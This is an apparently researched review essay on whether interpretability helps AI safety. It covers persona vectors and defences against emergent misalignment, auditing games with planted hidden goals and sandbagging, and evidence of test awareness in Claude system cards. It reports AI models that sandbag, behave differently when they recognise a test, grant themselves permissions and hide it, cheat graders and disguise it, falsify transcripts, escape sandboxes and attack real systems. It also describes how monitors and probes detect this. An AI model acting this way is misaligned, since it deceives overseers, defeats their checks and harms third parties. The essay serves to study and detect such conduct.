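The explanation has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Turning up individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for likely origins of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

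### Persona vectors and training data

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a trait that has already been named. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract a persona vector from an ordinary-language description of the trait. To get a vector for "evil", researchers ask a model the same questions with a prompt telling it to be evil and with one telling it to be helpful. The vector is the difference in means between the two sets of answers.

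Developers can use the vector to screen data before they train on it. They score how far each training answer points along the vector and compare that with the score for the model's own answer to the same question. If the training answer scores 0.9 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 0.3, training on that example will probably make the model more sycophantic.

The obvious simpler method is to have a language model read the training data and flag bad examples. This should catch advice never to see a doctor, but Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Even sequences of numbers can cause misalignment. Checking activations can help most with data like this, where a reader would notice little.

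Developers can also use a persona vector to limit what a model learns. During fine-tuning, they add the evil vector to the model's activations, and afterwards they remove it. Because the vector already supplies the evil that would help the model imitate the bad data, training is less likely to build it into the weights. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a version that uses an instruction instead of a vector. Developers tell the model during training that it is a malicious, evil assistant, then drop the instruction afterwards.

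Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also tested a defence of their own, which adds 5% more training data from ordinary, well-behaved conversations. It picks conversations that deliberately misaligned models find much harder to predict than the normal model does. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after each kind of harmful training:

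| Harmful training data | No defence | Persona vector | Inoculation prompt | Selected good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.3 |

The persona vector reduced misalignment by 97% on average, and the selected data reduced it by 94%. Each method was run only once, so that difference means little. The vector easily beat the inoculation prompt on this model, though the prompt worked better on a larger one.

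However, the vector interfered with maths training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's maths, its accuracy normally rose from 66% to 91%, but it fell to 38% when they added the evil vector at the strength used in the main tests. The model still reached 91% with either the inoculation prompt or the added data. Kaczér and colleagues concluded that carefully selected data was the best defence overall. They were judging their own method, but the maths result still counts against the vector.

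A November 2026 audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues), found further side effects. The researchers used steering to try to stop three models from learning sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) from data that displayed these traits. The steering changed refusals much more than the trait it was meant to control. Even at the highest strength, the models still hallucinated at rates of 70% to 95%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, however, fell sharply, in one model from 72% to 4%.

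That unintended effect was beneficial, but the sycophancy vector gave mixed results. In the largest model, it raised compliance with one set of unsafe requests from 42% to 59%, while another safety test showed no change. General knowledge and coherence stayed roughly the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the rise in compliance. The direction of steering can also have unexpected effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in a case involving bad medical advice, steering away from the bad persona during training made the misalignment spread more widely.

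### Removing a concept during training

In concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, researchers remove unwanted concepts while the model is training. They first identify a direction u for each concept, for example by looking at autoencoder features. Then they take that direction out of every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The vector u has length 1, so h · u is the amount of the concept present. If the unwanted concept is a malicious persona, gradient descent can no longer reduce the training error by making the model act more like that persona. It has to fit the examples another way, ideally by learning only the narrow task. The researchers stop removing the concept after training.

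*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related but less restrictive method. It compares autoencoder features in the model during training with the same features in a frozen copy of the original, and adds a penalty only when a feature linked to misalignment shifts in the harmful direction. Misalignment can still come back if training goes on long enough.

Inoculation prompts and added data are simpler ways to prevent the same kind of misalignment, and they don't require finding the right directions. Kaczér and colleagues didn't include concept ablation in their comparison, so their results don't show how it would rank. Concept ablation would be most valuable when developers can recognise an unwanted concept inside the model but can't write training examples that separate it from what they want the model to learn.

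### Looking for something nobody has named

Most of these comparisons begin with a concept the researcher already knows, as detection and steering require. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of autoencoders, argues that this is why autoencoders have done so badly. A linear probe can't be used to discover unknown concepts if nobody knows what examples to train it on.

The persona features are a good example, because someone trying to explain why a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank would have been unlikely to train a probe for sarcasm. To check whether they needed their misalignment test to find these features, Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the harmful training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

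In an early version of the data behind DeepMind's negative results, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe would presumably have learned these differences too, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's excellent performance on unfamiliar data.

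But simpler methods can also find surprises. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data and got similar results without autoencoders. One way is to train an ordinary probe, collect the texts on which it scores highest and see what they have in common. A probe can therefore help researchers discover what is wrong with labelled data. The case for autoencoders is stronger when there are no labels, though one participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results doubted that autoencoders produce better hypotheses than black-box methods, which don't need the large amount of computing it takes to train an autoencoder.

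Marks thinks that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems, and most of the rest from cases where people know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or its predictions of what people believe. Both could produce the same answers on every question people can check, so nobody could collect labelled examples to train a probe to distinguish them. If researchers could read the model's mechanisms, they might still be able to tell which one produced the answers.

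Marks and colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features by hand, without any examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made the task less impressive than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

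The evidence is strongest for detection. Linear probes and differences in means worked across hundreds of concepts, and the probes also worked on unfamiliar prompts. The probes take little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But both methods count as mechanistic interpretability only under the broad definition. Prompting is still the leading method for steering, and the newer results depend heavily on the task and the quality of the prompt. Debugging has produced the most interesting explanations, but few researchers have measured whether investigators would have found them without autoencoders.

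## Can auditors find problems planted in a model?

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps investigators by planting a fault for them to find. One team trains a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, and other people who don't know what it is try to identify it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists experiment on.

Finding a planted problem is a fair test of understanding because auditors have to think of the hypothesis themselves, and the team that planted the problem can check whether it is right. An explanation that is plausible but wrong will fail. In an audit of a released model, auditors who find nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers can also measure what each tool adds by having auditors examine the same model with different tools.

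### The hidden-objective audit

Sam Marks and colleagues described the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). Their model's objective was to please reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game's techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

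So people using interpretability can find a goal that a model conceals, at least when they know there is one to find. They might have succeeded without the autoencoders, using other techniques. The game also included no models without hidden goals, so it didn't test whether a team would see hidden goals where there were none.

An AI auditor can start the game afresh every time, whereas people can't repeat it once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers gave the same challenge to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent also found the hidden goal. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

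### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor to compare tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing. The stronger kind cut the confession rate of models trained on the documents from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

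The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right. This is lenient, because an auditor gets full marks even when nine of its guesses are wrong.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned the target's replies. The most successful one gave the target raw text to continue, without chat formatting, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads.

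White-box tools helped mainly with easy targets. Where the researchers had planted the problem with documents and used the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Autoencoders did little overall but helped considerably in one case. The auditor found a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 of 16 when it could see features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools.

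The comparison slightly favors the three black-box techniques because they came with a helper model that wrote the prompts, and no white-box tool had a similar helper. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, so most of their advantage came from the helper. The researchers did filter the white-box results to remove noise. AuditBench is good evidence about which tools an auditor should choose today, but weaker evidence about how much useful information a model's internals contain.

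The auditor received some of that information but didn't benefit from it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. The autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". The gap also affected black-box evidence, and it may shrink as auditors become more capable.

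### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can look useful just because it leads an auditor to ask better questions. To separate this effect from the benefit of seeing inside the model, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what models revealed about themselves in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each using its own hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite irrelevant facts, and a third had no training in explanation.

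An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| What the auditor received | No explanation training | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
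| Also autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model answered truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only relevance patching and plain gradients, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, helped reliably. The other tools mostly showed which facts the model represented, and it represents all ten because they are in the prompt. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% or less in those from autoencoder features.

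This result is awkward for mechanistic interpretability, since plain gradients are closely related to the older saliency maps. However, the autoencoders in both Pando and AuditBench were trained on the original models, before the behaviours were planted. If further training adds a new direction for the planted behaviour, these autoencoders may have no feature for it.

### Deliberate underperformance

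Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be given too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging in a game that included models that were not sandbagging.

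One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless its prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The passwords let the team prove that both models could do better.

The three benign models were included to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger and its poor results seemed suspicious.

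The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without training them, relying mainly on transcripts and prompts. They classified one of the five correctly, while flipping a coin would get two or three right on average. They suspected all three models without a planted problem and concluded that only Cedar, which had one, was fit for release.

The auditors would have done better to rely on linear probes. They trained probes on each model's activations when it was told to be honest and when it was told to be dishonest, then applied the probes to the tests. Cedar scored clearly higher than the trusted small model on many tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. The probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, as the other team had hoped, and gave no useful signal on Oak. Maple looked suspicious too, because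 the auditors had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger set, but they found this out only after the game.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had prominent features for hedging, refusal and programming errors, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But in the original Llama model, which had no planted problem, the most active feature was for refusing an unethical request, even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. The researchers disagreed about how much autoencoders would have helped.

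In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a test greatly improved its results on that test, which revealed that it had been made to underperform. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly with this method. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, where it later raised the success rate by about 35 percentage points. But the same training also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab had no planted problem. A model may perform below its ability without having been made to do so.

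A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore be better off training it than trying to detect sandbagging. But training wouldn't show whether the model had been hiding its abilities, which matters for deciding whether to trust it elsewhere. The game shows some ways detection can fail, but with only one team of auditors, it can't provide a reliable estimate of how often it would fail.

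### Are planted problems realistic?

The main objection to these tests is that planted problems may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its altered version on the same 10,000 passages of random web text, and calculated the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

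δ = average of (h_altered − h_original)

They then translated δ into words and used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with cooking. An AI auditor given these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

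The researchers present this apparent success for white-box methods as a warning, because they think the models had overfitted. A model trained only on examples about baking can reduce its errors by always leaning towards baking. When the researchers cancelled this bias in the activations, the models did worse on the planted data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tested its methods on AuditBench, likewise reports that the changes behind planted behaviours are concentrated in a few directions in the weights.

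Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data. One unrelated text for every ten planted ones greatly weakened the trace, although some models then learned the false facts less well. But Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing doesn't work reliably. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in up to seven ways each, and adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using a tool that describes activations in words, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

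Two other changes had larger effects. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers added them to the data for a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how a real problem would arise. They were also hard to find when a model learned them by imitating the answers of a model that had them. The tool identified 41.1% of quirks in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in the imitators. An auditing tool's score can therefore depend as much on how researchers planted the problem as on the tool.

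Zhong and colleagues reply that failure is informative even in an artificial test, because a method that can't recover a simple rule from a small model is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument holds only if planted problems are easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give reasons to doubt that they always are in *How to train your model organism*. Planting a problem can damage a model's other abilities, and that damage can make its internals harder to read.

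They retrained 80 of Pando's models with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which damaged the models less. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, improved most at revealing the rules in models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor result in Pando may therefore be partly due to how Zhong's team trained the models. But less damage didn't always help. Among medical models with planted biases, those with higher medical accuracy showed clearer internal signs of a racial bias, while those better at general conversation showed fainter signs of a gender bias. These are correlations, so something else about the training might explain them.

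The same researchers recommend undoing some of the damage by blending the altered weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered

In one model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 restored some of the lost abilities and left the bias about as strong as before. Setting q to 0.6 made the bias too weak to count as successfully planted.

Sandbagging that arose on its own could also be easier or harder to detect than the planted kind. Cedar and Oak learned when to underperform directly from examples, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to decide for itself which tests to fail might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. It might also represent its deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier for a probe to detect. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might also resist the training that exposed Cedar, for example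 by doing well whenever it suspected it was in training and continuing to sandbag elsewhere.

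## What interpretability has contributed to safety checks on released models

Audits of released models don't rely on planted problems, which may be unrealistic, but nobody knows for certain what problems a released model has. We can still ask whether the developer learned something from looking inside the model that other tests had missed, and whether it then acted differently. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with its models.

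### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Some of Anthropic's tests are honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, an AI assistant has been sharing a company's private techniques with students. It learns from the company's emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the files first without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of 100 such scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in over 80% of the scenarios that the situation looked like a test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from recognising tests.

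Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested misses any in which it recognizes the test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers looked for this unexpressed awareness in what they believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release.

The researchers first compared the finished model with an earlier version from the later stages of its training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer, ran both versions on the same prompts and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. On the honeypots, the largest rise was in a feature that responded to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also ranked high on one or more of the misbehaviour tests. For the honeypots, they measured activity only on the prompts, so these features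 couldn't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested.

Another comparison used only the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to each possible next token. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4:

Amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, the amplified score with α = 1 is 3. Text generated from the amplified scores mentioned testing more often and, in many cases, earlier. In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned a test when the normal Sonnet 4.5 did not.

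Neither comparison shows that the awareness affected what the model did. To find out, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent the awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and four were differences between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, and reran the honeypots.

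Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also brought misbehaviour back in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero. In the compliance scenario, the unsteered model had refused to delete the evidence files, without mentioning a test. When the researchers subtracted a direction for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

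Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. Subtracting the random features reduced remarks about testing less than subtracting the chosen ones did, and it caused no misbehaviour.

### How to read the 8%

The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for large effects that didn't make the model incoherent. A different strength could have given a different rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside tests.

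The random features were also a better control for the ten chosen features, which were the same size, than for the four directions from contrasting prompts, which varied in size. Any direction might represent more than awareness of tests. If one contained part of the model's representation of ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if awareness had nothing to do with it. The researchers thought this unlikely because their contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but they couldn't rule it out. They also noticed that the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. Steering may have impaired its reasoning.

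The effect varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Remarked on a test | Misbehaved without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sabotage result is the most reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 recognised every scenario as a test, but steering against that awareness raised its misbehaviour to only a few percent. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the same kind of scenario. If test awareness explained most of the improvement, removing it should have raised misbehaviour more. But, as with Mythos, nobody knows how much of the awareness the steering removed.

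Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement, which seems right. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. The researchers suspect that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. They also searched for features that had changed during training and found none related to deception or secrecy, though they describe the search as far from conclusive.

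Anthropic already had a reason to distrust the zero result, because the model kept saying that it was in a test. The interpretability work added evidence that awareness of testing affected behaviour even when the model didn't mention it, and showed roughly how much. This didn't stop the release, since even the steered model did no worse than its predecessors. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic went further and withheld the full results of a suite of extreme scenarios, because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour. In the system card passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic based that decision on transcripts in which the model often remarked on being tested, and inferred from those remarks that it was often aware without saying so. The transcripts were enough to make the decision without interpretability work.

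### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability methods regularly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, a tool that describes activations in words revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The much broader audit of Claude Mythos Preview used this tool along with autoencoder features, probes, steering, persona vectors and similar vectors for emotions, though mostly on early versions of the model.

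In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the conversations in its main behavioural audit. The percentage depends heavily on what is counted. The model showed awareness of a possible test, spoken or unspoken, in only 7.6% of its individual turns but in more than half of the complete investigations. Investigations that ended with an open discussion of the evaluation may account for part of the last figure.

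The researchers also applied the tool to 465 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for programming. It flagged unspoken awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns. This is good evidence that the tool doesn't flag this awareness indiscriminately, but false alarms might be more frequent in the audit's dramatic scenarios, which have little in common with ordinary programming. Results from a probe for the same awareness agreed only weakly with the tool's, so 29% is best treated as a rough estimate.

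Anthropic also used autoencoder features to look for problems during training. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and flagged the training transcripts in which any of them was unusually active. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups to filter out harmless cases, such as a model only reading about deception, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

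In one transcript, the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would decide its score, while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without the tool for it. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it planned this. The solution was valid, so someone reading the transcript might not have objected, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral ones.

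Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this search had found, which is the clearest case in the card of internal evidence changing what the developer did. However, what Anthropic calls its most notable finding about training came from a review that didn't use the model's internals, in which language models summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. The review found that the model tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of training episodes.

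### Evidence about intent

The internal methods were most distinctive when Anthropic investigated what a model was doing when it misbehaved. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that removed itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the harmless reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the tool that describes activations labeled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection".

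In another case, internal evidence helped clear the model of part of the suspicion. The model had instructions not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once it had seen the answer. It then submitted the number and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning was already incriminating, since it said the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the internal evidence mainly helped to separate the accident from the cover-up.

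The written reasoning was less helpful in a task that prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added an unused line to its code to say that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about who might check the code, but the descriptions of its activations referred to graders and to cheating detection. When it deleted a test file in a different task, the descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned grading so persistently, and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

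Anthropic was fairly confident that the model in these cases was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means, and the cases don't show that it had a secret plan. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that the stakes were fairly low and that the final version seems to behave better.

Explaining why the model acted this way was harder. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue each one repeatedly. Adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the destructive action more likely, and adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made it less likely. The calm vectors apparently reduced how much the model deliberated before acting, which people probably would not have guessed from the transcripts.

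A feature for unsafe code, however, gave poor control over the model's behaviour. In one transcript, where the model was hunting for login credentials, turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the hunting, because the model treated it as dangerous and refused. The researchers also struggled to link the changes that training made in the model's misbehaviour to particular features. In some cases they did better by searching the training data for the commands the model had used, which requires no interpretability.

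### Did any release depend on it?

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. One of roughly a dozen checks was an automated audit in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use.

Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, when it monitored the model in internal use. Anthropic says the checks hadn't put enough pressure on the model in long tasks, the worst behaviour was rare, and a one-day limit had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can make a scenario seem more real to it, but doesn't add situations that the testers left out.

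Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it feared the model would give attackers a large supply of unknown security flaws, as Zvi explains in *Claude Mythos*. It did not base the decision on anything it found in the model's internals. When it released Mythos 5.1 later that year, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the decisive evidence was again behavioural.

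Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

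This is the problem Anthropic had with Sonnet 4.5, and its internal measurements suggest that it has grown. In the newer method, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different method, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

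A high score still isn't enough to tell whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, having found little or no estimate of the effect in the 5.2 system card. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an intervention. If Anthropic reran the sandbox scenarios while suppressing test awareness, as it did with Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, readers could better judge how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% to believe.

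### Other developers

OpenAI's published description of how it measures alignment refers to its GPT-6.2 system cards and lists three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models during training and real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. All three rely on models' behavior, and none requires examining their activations. OpenAI researchers have used model internals to study misalignment, as in their work on the toxic persona feature, but the company doesn't list such methods among its main measurements.

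OpenAI builds some of its tests from real use instead of making a model treat a test as real. It has a new model continue past conversations with identifying details removed. For longer tasks, another language model imitates the responses of the computer tools. This approach doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the activations, but mistakes in the imitation can still reveal that the task is a test.

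OpenAI also found that models that do a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. This may be because of what the models infer a test is measuring. If so, developers can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer than it is, or that suppressing this awareness will always make a test more like real use.

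Google DeepMind's published investigations, including those of Gemini's training transcripts and resistance to shutdown, have also relied on written evidence. Nearly all the public evidence about pre-release checks of model internals therefore comes from Anthropic, which usually assesses its own methods as well as its own models.

### What investigators had after things went wrong

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected by mistake. Investigators needed to know whether the models had understood that their targets were real.

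In one case, investigators examined the written reasoning of an early version of Opus 4.6 and questioned the model afterwards. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model considered that the target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When questioned, it described the target as built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise the other 21%. The two kinds of evidence agree, but both are the model's own words. If a feature representing real-world victims had been active while the model wrote about an exercise, investigators would have had a reason to doubt its account.

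Investigators had a similar difficulty after July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

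Transcripts were especially unreliable evidence in this investigation because the agents, expecting a scorer to read them, had looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out more skilful ones. Activations recorded at the time would have been harder for the agents to falsify. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can't examine a model's internals without access to its weights or a record of its activations, however good their methods are.

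OpenAI concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the agents' text, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running. The incident is therefore at least as good an argument for using this simpler, existing method as for reading activations, which is what Henry, who develops probes, takes from it. Model internals might still have helped investigators reconstruct what the agents were doing.

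### How much assurance the checks supplied

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's full argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A main claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, on the training its current models received, and on its alignment assessment of those models. Interpretability contributes mainly to the assessment, which also includes extensive behavioural testing. Other parts of the argument concern the models' limited ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would contain them.

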